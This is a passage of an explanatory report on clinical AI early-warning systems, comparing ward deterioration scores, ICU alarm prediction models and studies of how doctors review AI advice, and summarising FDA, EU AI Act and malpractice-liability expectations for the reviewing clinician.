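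Thomas Nahass, Joseph Hanna and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. They compared high-risk patients, those who scored 60 or more, before and after the hospitals introduced the notifications. The study covered 23,132 of these patients at 11 hospitals, including two large academic centres and three community hospitals without trainees (Perry, 2026, *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*). Rutgers Health gives the main figures in *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*.

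| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients who died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| High-risk stays with a rapid response activation | 25.3% | 37.5% |

The raw difference is one fewer death for every 22 high-risk patients. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.82, which would lower a death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%, or one fewer death for every 30 patients. Some of the raw fall therefore came from differences between the earlier and later patients. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

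Extra visits by the team are unlikely to explain the whole fall in deaths. Per 100 high-risk stays, activations rose by 12.2 and adjusted deaths fell by about 3.3, so more than one in four of the extra activations would have had to prevent a death. It is more likely that the team also reached some patients earlier than it otherwise would have, or that other changes in care contributed.

Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes the system as activating the team automatically. But more than six in ten high-risk stays had no recorded activation even after the change. Either the team looked at many notifications and decided not to go, or its members saw patients without recording a formal activation. Clinician review therefore continued, but it no longer depended on a ward nurse or doctor first deciding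 that a patient was ill enough to justify a call. Critical-care staff learned of the patient regardless and decided for themselves what to do.

### What the patients scoring 55 to 59 can show

Nahass and colleagues also looked at patients who scored 55 to 59, just too low to trigger a notification, to check whether care had improved for other reasons. These patients were on the same wards, with the same nurses and doctors. If better staffing or newer treatments had reduced deaths across the hospitals, fewer of these patients should have died too. Their odds ratio was 0.99, practically no change.

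This is good evidence against a general improvement. It also counts against a subtler bias. If staff measured patients more often after training, they would catch more brief peaks in the score, and some patients would move from the 55–59 group into the high-risk group. Those patients would be sicker than the average in the group they left and healthier than the average in the group they joined, so the death rate would fall in both groups without anyone being saved, but the rate in the 55–59 group did not fall.

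The comparison doesn't rule out other improvements that mainly helped the sickest patients. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* (2024) reports that the hospital group had also introduced a sepsis alert and begun reviewing deaths. A patient with severe sepsis is more likely to score 75 than 57, so an effective sepsis alert could produce this pattern. The 55–59 band is also narrow, and if it contained few deaths, an odds ratio of 0.99 would be compatible with a moderate fall in mortality.

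The investigators credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the automatic notifications. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm". But education and awareness should also have helped a patient who scored 58. If the 0.99 is accurate, the benefit came from something that happened only at higher scores, most likely the notification.

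### A weaker score than one worked out by hand

The Epic index did badly in the largest comparison of its kind. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) tested six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient moved from a ward to intensive care or died on the ward.

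Three of the scores were commercial AI products: the Epic index, the Rothman Index and eCART, which combines many decision trees and uses trends in the patient's readings. The other three add up points for abnormal vital signs. The best known is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which a nurse can work out without a computer. Edelson and colleagues set each score's threshold to match the specificity of a NEWS of 7, the usual level for an urgent response. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

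| Score and threshold | AUROC | Patients flagged | Deteriorating patients flagged beforehand | Flagged patients who deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, 97 | 0.895 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 27% |
| NEWS2, 8 | 0.831 | 13.9% | 65.4% | 22% |
| NEWS, 7 | 0.829 | 14.2% | 67.3% | 22% |
| Rothman Index, 24 | 0.828 | 8.0% | 47.5% | 27% |
| Epic index, 54 | 0.808 | 10.5% | 53.7% | 24% |
| MEWS, 4 | 0.757 | 16.7% | 64.9% | 18% |

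At this threshold, the Epic index missed nearly half of the patients who deteriorated, and NEWS missed a third. The Epic index flagged fewer patients, which partly explains the difference. But with lower thresholds for both, it flagged more patients than NEWS (33.5% vs. 31.8%) and still caught fewer deteriorations (82.0% vs. 84.2%).

The study also reports a median warning time of one hour for the Epic index, eight hours for NEWS and 11 for eCART. Edelson and colleagues counted every deterioration without an alert as a warning time of zero, and 46% of the Epic index's warning times were zero, so its median falls among the shortest warnings it gave. Most of the deteriorating patients it did flag had far more than an hour's notice, so its main weakness was missing patients rather than warning late.

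Two of the investigators hold patents on eCART, and one has a stake in the company that sells it. This is a reason to be cautious about eCART's lead, but less so about the result for NEWS, which is free. The comparison may also have been slightly unfair to the Epic index, because clinicians could see its scores during the study, and a correct alert can look false if treatment prevents the deterioration. Edelson and colleagues found similar results at campuses with and without mobile alerts, which is somewhat reassuring. They also note that the Epic index appeared to beat NEWS in two earlier studies, which used different definitions of deterioration.

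### Testing whether the response matters more than the ranking

A patient benefits only if the score flags her in time, someone acts on the flag, and the action works. A better response can therefore make up for a weaker score.

Combining the Yale and New Jersey figures gives a rough estimate of how many deteriorating patients the team would see. Of 100 patients who will deteriorate, the Epic index flags about 54 and eCART 76. If the team sees 25.3% of flagged patients, as in New Jersey before the notifications, it sees 14 of those flagged by the Epic index and 19 of those flagged by eCART. If it sees 37.5%, as it did afterwards, it sees 20 and 29. Raising the visit rate while keeping the Epic index therefore reaches about as many patients as switching to eCART at the old rate. This assumes that the New Jersey rates apply to Yale's deteriorating patients, who were probably more likely than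 average to get a visit.

AUROC reflects how a score ranks all patients, so it also matters less to a hospital that acts only on the highest scores. Before the change in New Jersey, nearly a quarter of patients who scored 60 or more died, so the notifications sent the team to people in serious danger. At Yale, too, about as many flagged patients deteriorated with the Epic index as with NEWS.

At Kaiser Permanente in California, nurses working remotely review the records of patients whom a different model has flagged, and contact the hospital's response team if they are concerned. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, found that mortality within 30 days of an alert was 16% lower than in a comparison group (relative risk 0.84, confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). A similar benefit from a different model gives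 some support to the idea that the organised response accounts for most of the improvement. But neither study randomised patients, and Edelson and colleagues point out that Kaiser's lower mortality came without any demonstrated change in care. If the response explains the benefit, researchers should be able to find some difference in what staff did.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, a Stanford study, tested the response to the Epic index more directly. It used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above an alert threshold with those just below it. A patient who scores 65 is hardly sicker than one who scores 64, but only the first triggers an alert and a joint assessment by the nurse and doctor. A sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is therefore probably due to the response. According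 to Edelson and colleagues, patients above the threshold appeared less likely to need a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or treatment for cardiac arrest.

That result supports the idea that acting on the Epic index helps, but these studies are hard to compare. A rapid response call counted as a bad outcome at Stanford, where the ward team was supposed to prevent it, and as part of the treatment in New Jersey. The design also measures the effect only for patients near the threshold, who may benefit more or less than those with much higher scores.

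Researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York ran the same kind of model for two groups of patients on four wards but sent alerts for only one group. Patients were ranked the same way in both groups, so any difference between the groups would have to come from the response to the alerts or from the patients and wards themselves. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* credits the alerts with earlier intervention. The study had only 2,740 patients and didn't randomise them.

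CONCERN is the main evidence against the explanation that the response matters most. It displayed a passive icon, with no notification and no new rule for calling the team, yet its reported reduction in deaths was about twice as large. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one covers nearly everyone on the units and the other only patients who were already very ill. Still, if the explanation were right, the icon should have achieved little. CONCERN's effect may be exaggerated, for the reasons above. Or nurses' worry may be more useful to doctors than another summary of vital signs they could look up themselves, in which case the content of a warning matters as well as its delivery.

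So the response probably explains part of the New Jersey result, but any response is still limited by how well the score ranks patients by risk. At Yale, a threshold of 65 on the Epic index would have caught only 30% of deteriorations, and a threshold of 54 caught 54%. A threshold of 60 would fall between these, so at a hospital like Yale, roughly half of deteriorating patients or more would never trigger a notification. They would depend on the ward staff as before, or do worse if staff came to rely on the system to call for help.

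No trial has compared passive display with automatic notification using the same score. Such a trial would be fairly simple to run. A hospital could show the Epic index on every ward and randomly choose the wards where a score of 60 also notifies the team. A third group of wards, where a high NEWS triggers the same notification, would show whether the AI adds anything to a free score.

### The Danish study behind the November reports

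Yesil reported in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (November 2026) that complex models add almost nothing to simple scores except among patients who are already unstable. The claim comes from a study of 15 Danish hospitals, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* and first released as a preprint called *Complex models, marginal benefits*. The published version covers about 2.08 million hospital encounters from 2018 to 2023.

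The researchers built a machine-learning score from vital signs, laboratory results and medical history, and tested how well it predicted death within 24 hours. Its AUROC in the preprint was 0.932, compared with 0.902 for NEWS. They then calculated net benefit, which adds one point for each death correctly predicted and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. If a hospital acts on any risk above 1%, it is in effect willing to accept 99 false alarms to correctly predict one death, so each false alarm subtracts 1/99 of a point. A model that correctly predicts three more deaths per 10,000 patients but gives 119 more false alarms has a net gain equivalent to 1.8 correctly predicted deaths.

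That is also the largest gain over NEWS that the preprint found, at 1.8 per 10,000 patients. Yesil gives 1.9 for the published version, with a gain of 0.9 per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4 and 78.1 per 10,000 among those with a NEWS of 7 or more.

The study shows that a hospital would gain far more per patient monitored in the high-risk group, but "only help high-risk patients" is a misleading summary of these figures because the low-risk group is so much larger. If one patient in 100 had a NEWS of 7 or more, a gain of 78.1 per 10,000 in that group would amount to about 0.8 per 10,000 patients overall. The gain among low-risk patients would amount to about the same if they made up most of the rest. This calculation is approximate because each figure is the maximum across a range of thresholds, but the model could be finding as many extra deaths among apparently stable patients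 as among unstable ones.

The overall gain is also small because death within a day is rare, so no model can find many more cases per 10,000 patients. The Yale study also counted transfers to intensive care. At the higher threshold, eCART caught 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS, or about 41 per 10,000 stays, while flagging fewer patients. Edelson and colleagues call that a meaningful advantage. The two results don't contradict each other, because the Danish researchers studied a different model and subtracted false alarms.

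Neither study shows that patients fared better. The Danish study used old records, and a correct prediction of death may be about a patient staff already know is dying. Patients with a NEWS of 7 or more should already be getting urgent attention because of that score. A model that ranks them better could help a response team decide whom to see first, but a trial would need to test whether that saves more of them.

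## Predicting deterioration inside the intensive-care unit

On an ordinary ward, hours can pass between checks of vital signs, so an alert may be the first sign that a patient is getting worse. In intensive care, monitors measure heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen continuously, and a nurse is usually close to the bed. Staff adjust drugs, fluids and ventilator settings throughout the day. An alert there is useful only if it comes well before staff would notice the problem from the monitors or at the bedside, and if they can distinguish it from the other alarms.

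### 187 audible alarms per bed per day

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

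Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Brushing teeth can set off an alarm for a stopped heart. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Other counts are similar or worse. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, of which 86% to 99.5% are false. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes a week in which staff in a children's unit logged 2,176 alarms. About 68% were false, and staff had set off another 26% while handling the patient or equipment. Only 5% led to a change in treatment.

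Drew and colleagues also describe a death, publicised in 2010, in which a monitored patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing the alarms, and federal investigators named alarm fatigue as a contributing cause.

### One alarm for circulatory failure

Most intensive-care alarms sound when a single measurement crosses a limit for a few seconds. Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2020), in *Early prediction of circulatory failure in the intensive care unit*, tried to combine many measurements into a few earlier and more accurate alarms. They used records from the 60-bed intensive-care unit at Bern University Hospital in Switzerland. A fuller preprint, *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure in the intensive care unit* (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2019), explains the method.

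Every five minutes, the system estimates the risk that a patient will go into circulatory failure within the next eight hours. A patient is in circulatory failure if their blood lactate is raised, which suggests that tissues are short of oxygen, and they either have low blood pressure or are receiving drugs that support the circulation. The full model uses 112 variables, including lactate, blood pressure, heart rate, age and drug doses, along with their recent trends and how often staff measured them. A version with only 17 variables performed almost as well.

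The system caught 90% of the episodes in the test data, 82% of them more than two hours ahead. About 30% of its alarms were correct. It raised 0.05 alarms per patient per hour, or 1.2 a day, a rate kept down partly by a 30-minute pause after each alarm. In a full 60-bed unit, staff would get about 72 alarms a day, about 50 of them false.

That is far fewer than in San Francisco, although the San Francisco count also included alarms for heart rhythms and loose electrodes. ETH Zurich, where much of the team worked, claimed in a 2020 press release, *Circulatory failure is predictable*, that the method could cut the number of alarms by 90%. A unit would see that reduction only if it switched off the alarms the system is meant to replace. Switching off low-blood-pressure alarms would be hard to justify, because a nurse needs to know at once if a patient starts bleeding. If the unit kept its old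 alarms, the new system would add to them.

The 90% sensitivity also includes many episodes that clinicians would have expected. The 11,046 patients who had circulatory failure averaged more than four episodes each, so most episodes were recurrences in patients already known to be unstable. Sensitivity was above 95% in the first eight hours after admission but about 83% after the first day.

The system did worst with neurosurgical patients, for whom only 8% of alarms were correct. Doctors often deliberately keep these patients' blood pressure high to protect the brain, and brain injury can itself raise lactate. Such a patient can meet the definition of circulatory failure without being in shock.

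### Respiratory failure up to a day ahead

Several of the same researchers later built a system to predict moderate or severe respiratory failure. In *RMS*, Hüser, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used an enlarged set of Bern records, with 55,858 admissions. They defined respiratory failure by the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air the patient breathes.

| | Circulatory failure (2020) | Respiratory failure (2025) |
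|---|---|---|
| Prediction window | 8 hours | 24 hours |
| Variables used | 112 | 15 |
| Episodes caught | 90% | 80% |
| Alarms that were correct | 30% | 45% |
| Warning time | 82% more than 2 hours ahead | 65% more than 10 hours ahead |
| Alarms per patient per day | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Silence after an alarm | 30 minutes | 4 hours |

The newer system may have a higher share of correct alarms because respiratory failure is common in intensive care, affecting 44% of the patients in the Bern records, and because a 24-hour window allows more time for the predicted failure to occur. It isn't necessarily better at identifying which patients will deteriorate. A fairer comparison is with a simple alarm based on blood oxygen and oxygen supply, which the researchers built themselves to represent ordinary practice. On days when patients had no respiratory failure, the new system gave two-thirds fewer false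 alarms than the simple one.

The newer system also depends less on staff decisions. The most important input to the circulatory model was lactate, which staff measure more often when they are worried. The respiratory model relies mainly on continuous oxygen readings and ventilator settings.

Hüser and colleagues left drug data out of their model because a version that included it did poorly on records from Amsterdam, where doctors used diuretics, heparin and the sedative propofol differently. Without drug data, 38% of the model's alarms in Amsterdam were correct at the same sensitivity, and retraining it on local data did not significantly improve its performance.

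A companion model predicts whether a patient will need a breathing tube again within 48 hours of its removal, which happened after 11% of removals. At a strict threshold, it identified only a fifth of these cases, but 80% of its warnings were correct. A warning could be useful to a doctor about to remove a tube, since she can reconsider and wait.

Both systems have been tested on old records, without affecting any patient's care. ETH Zurich said in 2020 that a prototype of the circulatory prediction system existed but needed clinical studies before routine use. In December 2025, Hüser and colleagues were still calling for prospective trials of the respiratory one.

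### When good treatment makes an alarm look false

As with ward alerts, a correct alarm looks false in old records if treatment prevented the crisis. This probably happens more often in intensive care because staff treat patients quickly there.

Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't identify cases in which treatment after an alarm prevented the failure, so they expect that more than 30% of the alarms were correct. If 70 of every 100 alarms seemed false but treatment prevented failure after 20 of them, the true figure would be 50%. But someone could defend any inaccurate alarm with the same argument. Treatment records can at least limit how far it applies, because if staff started or increased a treatment after only 15 of the 70 alarms, new treatment can't have prevented more than 15 failures.

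Whether an alarm counts as correct can depend on which treatment the doctor chooses. For example, a patient may have raised lactate and blood pressure that is falling but still acceptable. If fluids restore the pressure, the patient never meets the definition of circulatory failure, and the alarm counts as false. If the doctor instead starts noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, the patient meets the definition immediately and the alarm counts as correct, even though either treatment may have prevented a collapse.

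Treatment also affects what a model learns. Suppose 100 patients show the same warning signs, and 60% of such patients will go into circulatory failure if nobody acts. Staff treat 80 of them early, which cuts their risk to 10%. Eight of the patients treated early and 12 of the other 20 then go into circulatory failure. A model trained without data on who was treated early learns that the signs carry a 20% risk, while one trained with that data learns a risk of 10% for the patients treated early and 60% for the others.

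These figures all accurately describe what happened in that unit, but they become dangerous if a doctor takes a low score to mean that the patient doesn't need treatment. The 20% risk is low only because staff usually treat such patients, and a patient whose doctor withholds treatment because of it faces a 60% risk. The model would also underestimate the risk in a hospital where staff respond more slowly.

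Both Swiss teams recommend updating their models with new local data, which is sensible when patients and practice change. But if staff respond well to the alarms, fewer of the flagged patients will go into failure, and a model retrained on those records may learn that the warning signs are harmless. A unit could check for this by silencing a random share of the new alarms, while leaving the ordinary monitors on, and comparing outcomes for similar patients with and without an alarm.

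### Doctors given safe and unsafe treatment advice

The best evidence on how intensive-care doctors review AI comes from Imperial College London, though it concerns treatment advice rather than warnings. The researchers studied sepsis because nobody knows the ideal doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs such as noradrenaline) for an individual patient, so a doctor can't check the AI's advice against an agreed answer.

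Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 2025) put 38 doctors in a simulated unit with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the doctors made an assessment and chose doses for the next hour. They then saw doses supposedly recommended by an AI and could change their own. They also said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers had invented all the recommendations, and two of the six each doctor saw were unsafe.

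Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that also counts doctors who didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. A senior colleague would probably have stopped it, but doctors often asked for a second opinion anyway, in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, 36% after seeing safe advice and 57% after seeing unsafe advice. The 29% for safe recommendations leaves out these requests, so it is fairer to compare it with 83% than with 92%.

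Whether 83% is good enough depends on how often the AI gives unsafe advice. If 10 in every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who behaved as they did here would stop about eight of them, along with 287 safe ones. Stopping a safe recommendation needn't harm the patient if the doctor's own plan is also safe. But if the AI's advice were better than ordinary practice, stopping so many safe recommendations would remove much of its benefit.

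The conditions also made unsafe advice unusually easy to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, there was no time pressure, and the doctors knew that nobody had tested the AI on current patients. Festor and colleagues accept that using such extreme doses may have inflated the rate at which doctors stopped them.

Advice that doctors rejected may still have influenced them. Doctors changed vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. For comparison, among the half of the doctors whose eye movements the researchers could track, a doctor's first dose typically differed from the group's average by 0.04. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which would have provided some protection on a real unit.

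In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse also made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, went from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it.

#### What explanations changed

The screen showed four kinds of explanation beside each recommendation, including the patient data that had influenced it most and the predicted effect on the risk of death. Such explanations are supposed to help doctors see why advice is bad. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, but almost all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. There was no clear increase for the explanations, although the sample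 was too small to rule one out.

Doctors hardly need an explanation to see that a dose is far too high, so this was a weak test of whether explanations help. Explanations might matter more when the advice is wrong but plausible.

An earlier experiment suggests that explanations don't make advice more persuasive either. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed for patients described on a computer. On average, AI advice shifted fluid doses by 90 ml an hour from those chosen by doctors who had no advice, and the same advice with a simple explanation shifted them by 85 ml an hour. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful didn't follow the advice more closely.

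These results are limited evidence of how well doctors would review a warning. A doctor can recognize an extreme dose by reading it, but she has to examine the patient to find out whether an alarm is false. If the system misses a patient who is about to deteriorate, she has no warning to review, much as a radiologist has no mark to review when the AI misses a cancer on a mammogram.

### Outcomes for patients

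There is far less evidence on patient outcomes in intensive care than on wards. The ward studies had weaknesses, but they counted deaths among tens of thousands of patients. CONCERN's trial included 21 intensive-care units, but its main result combines them with other units. The Swiss studies measured accuracy on old records, and the Imperial experiments involved no real patients.

Netcare, a South African hospital group, has tested an AI system in its own intensive-care and high-care units. According to ITWeb, the system uses a neural network to analyse heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and breathing rate, and Netcare developed it with the German company TCC. Netcare calls the study successful and has applied to the national regulator to distribute the technology. But ITWeb's article doesn't include accuracy figures, mention a comparison group or report whether patients did better.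 The study assessed how well the algorithm predicted complications, and good predictions don't show that patients benefit. Festor and colleagues cite a kidney-injury alert that performed well on old records but worsened patients' outcomes when it was used.

A single hospital would struggle to show an effect on deaths. About 6% of the patients in the original Bern records died in intensive care. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative fall in that rate, a trial would need about 23,000 patients in each group, or roughly seven years of admissions at Bern. A trial measuring hours spent in circulatory failure would need far fewer. Longer failure was associated with higher mortality in Bern, but Hyland and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the failure caused the deaths. Doctors' choice of drugs also partly determines when failure begins under the researchers' definition, so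 a trial would need an outcome that staff can't change by choosing fluids over noradrenaline.

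## What regulators and courts expect of the reviewing clinician

The doctors in the Imperial simulation were under no time pressure and could ask for a second opinion. Many clinicians who review AI outputs have neither advantage, but regulators rely on them to catch errors, and courts may hold them responsible for the ones they miss.

### When US law treats software as a medical device

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from the rules for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains where it draws the line in guidance that isn't legally binding. The current version is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To be exempt, software must meet four conditions:

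- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
- It gives a health professional recommendations, and does not replace or direct her judgement.
- It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

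To help clinicians review software recommendations independently, the FDA recommends that makers disclose the software's inputs, explain in plain language how they built and tested it, and point out missing or unusual data for the patient. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Although the software reads the radiologist's report instead of the image and the decision isn't urgent, it still counts as a device because the doctor can't tell which information it used or which variables mattered most.

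Software for urgent decisions also fails the independent-review condition. The FDA reasons that a professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" of the advice, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. It revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the revision moved urgency into this condition but left the overall approach unchanged. The FDA still hasn't defined which decisions are urgent. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026), the agency now lets software give a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

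None of the main hospital screening and alert tools qualifies for the exemption. Software that marks and assesses abnormalities on a mammogram is a device because it analyses an image, however well it explains its marks. A sepsis alert is a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. The FDA also lists as a device software that uses hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration, because repeated readings form a pattern and the warning is urgent. The Epic Deterioration Index appears to fit that description closely.

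### Early-warning scores that the FDA has cleared

The FDA has authorised several early-warning products, always as an addition to clinical judgement.

| Product | Authorised | Intended patients | Limit on its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis ImmunoScore | 2024 | Adults with suspected sepsis and a blood culture ordered | Not the sole basis for judging sepsis |
| eCART | June 2024 | Adults on wards | Does not replace clinical judgement |
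| Etiometry's risk indices | April 2026 (latest version) | Intensive-care patients, with age limits for each index | No decision based solely on the indices |
| Bayesian Health's sepsis flag | April 2026 | Adults in emergency and acute care | Not the sole basis for judging sepsis |

AgileMD (2024), which sells the eCART risk score, announced eCART's clearance on 25 June 2024. The score estimates a ward patient's risk of dying or moving to intensive care, whatever the illness.

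ImmunoScore gives one score after a doctor suspects sepsis, and ranks the 22 measurements behind that score. MedTech Dive reports that ImmunoScore's authorisation was based on a study of 750 people at three sites. Bayesian Health's product, which Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Clears AI-Based Sepsis Detection System for Approval* identifies as TREWS, monitors patients continuously, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis.

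The FDA lists medications, procedures and consult orders among the cleared product's 115 inputs. Doctors' suspicions could therefore influence the flag, although the developers left antibiotics out of the version studied earlier. The FDA cleared the product as substantially equivalent to ImmunoScore, which doesn't establish that the flag reduces deaths.

In June 2026, Innolitics' *Software Device To Aid In The Prediction Or Diagnosis Of Sepsis* listed only two products in the FDA's class for sepsis software. Epic's sepsis model was not among them, though hundreds of hospitals use it. According to MedTech Dive, it was unclear whether such tools counted as devices until the FDA's 2022 guidance described them that way. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write separate rules for models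 that academic medical centres develop and use themselves.

The FDA regulates urgent alerts partly because clinicians lack time to check them, yet it clears those alerts on the understanding that clinicians won't rely on them alone. This is defensible because a regulated maker must also meet requirements for testing and quality control, but the doctor who receives the alert still lacks time to check it.

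### What the EU AI Act asks of makers and hospitals

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also requires makers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

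A radiologist can override a mammography score just by deciding differently. Being able to stop the system matters more when it acts before anyone agrees, for example by automatically notifying a rapid response team.

Article 26 sets duties for the organisations that use these systems. A hospital must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must tell the maker and the authorities and suspend use. It must also choose and support overseers who have the necessary "competence, training and authority". The article doesn't explicitly require that overseers have enough time, but a hospital could hardly claim to support a nurse who has too many alerts to check.

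In *The EU AI Act* (2026), Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. They give August 2026 as the deadline, but the Digital Omnibus has since moved it. The Omnibus amendments were in force by late July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the Act's listed fields | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
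| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The 2028 date applies to AI in medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes that the final text kept these products under the high-risk rules, despite a proposal to move them to another part of the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for some existing systems, so some software already in hospitals may stay exempt from the new duties for longer. Europe's separate medical device rules apply in the meantime.

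### Where a human must read, and where software can decide

The rules on who may read a scan are separate from the rules on selling software. Under the US Mammography Quality Standards Act, only qualified physicians may interpret mammograms, and they must read at least 960 in two years to stay qualified. Topol's suggestion of letting AI clear very low-risk mammograms would therefore require changing these rules. Germany's screening programme requires two doctors to read each mammogram, so it can't drop one of them on the basis of a European certificate for software as a second reader alone.

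In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, without a clinician interpreting the images. The software examines photographs of the retina and recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screen in 12 months.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system at ten primary care sites, where staff took retinal photographs after brief training. An independent reading centre judged the same patients from more detailed images. Before the trial, the investigators set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

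Among the 819 patients with usable results, the software flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy (87% sensitivity) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (90% specificity).

This trial tested the AI alone, in the setting where clinics would use it, unlike the large mammography trials. It didn't measure whether patients kept their sight. The arrangement also limits the harm from errors, because a specialist examines everyone referred and most missed patients should be screened again a year later, a delay that would be too long for a missed case of sepsis.

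### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

A US malpractice plaintiff generally has to show that a doctor's care fell below a reasonable professional standard and caused harm. Courts have decided very few cases about doctors who overruled AI, so researchers have studied mock jurors instead.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 people a description of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and varied what the AI had found. The table shows the approximate share who sided with the patient.

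| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, and its flags are often wrong | 49% | 73% |

Participants were much harsher on a radiologist who missed an abnormality if the AI had found it than if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who agreed with the AI fared little better than one who used no AI. Telling participants about the AI's false alarms removed the added harshness in the brain bleed case but had less effect in the cancer case.

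These results give radiologists a reason to follow a flag even when they think it is wrong. In the NHS arbitration experiment, about one in 26 dismissed AI flags was for a woman who had or later developed cancer. A radiologist who recalled all 26 women would send 25 for needless tests, but those women would have little reason to sue. If she dismissed all 26 flags, there would be a record that the AI had flagged the one cancer she missed. Researchers can use logs of rejected alerts, such as those PRAIM's software keeps, to study clinician review, but a plaintiff's lawyer could also use them as evidence.

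If fear of a lawsuit makes radiologists accept nearly every flag, their review will no longer prevent many recalls of healthy women. The experiment can't show how often this happens. Its participants read a short description, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating as a jury, and every case involved a real abnormality that the radiologist had missed.

An earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), found a similar incentive in treatment decisions. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting AI advice that matched standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors gained no comparable advantage by rejecting the advice.

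### The dispute over responsibility

Defenders of clinician review argue that it catches dangerous errors and gives the patient someone who can explain a decision and answer for it. Their best evidence comes from errors a clinician can see. The NHS arbitrators dismissed 2,307 false AI flags, and the Imperial doctors stopped 83% of unsafe treatment recommendations. In Lehnen and colleagues' German study, radiologists found 13 cancers the AI had missed, four of them aggressive.

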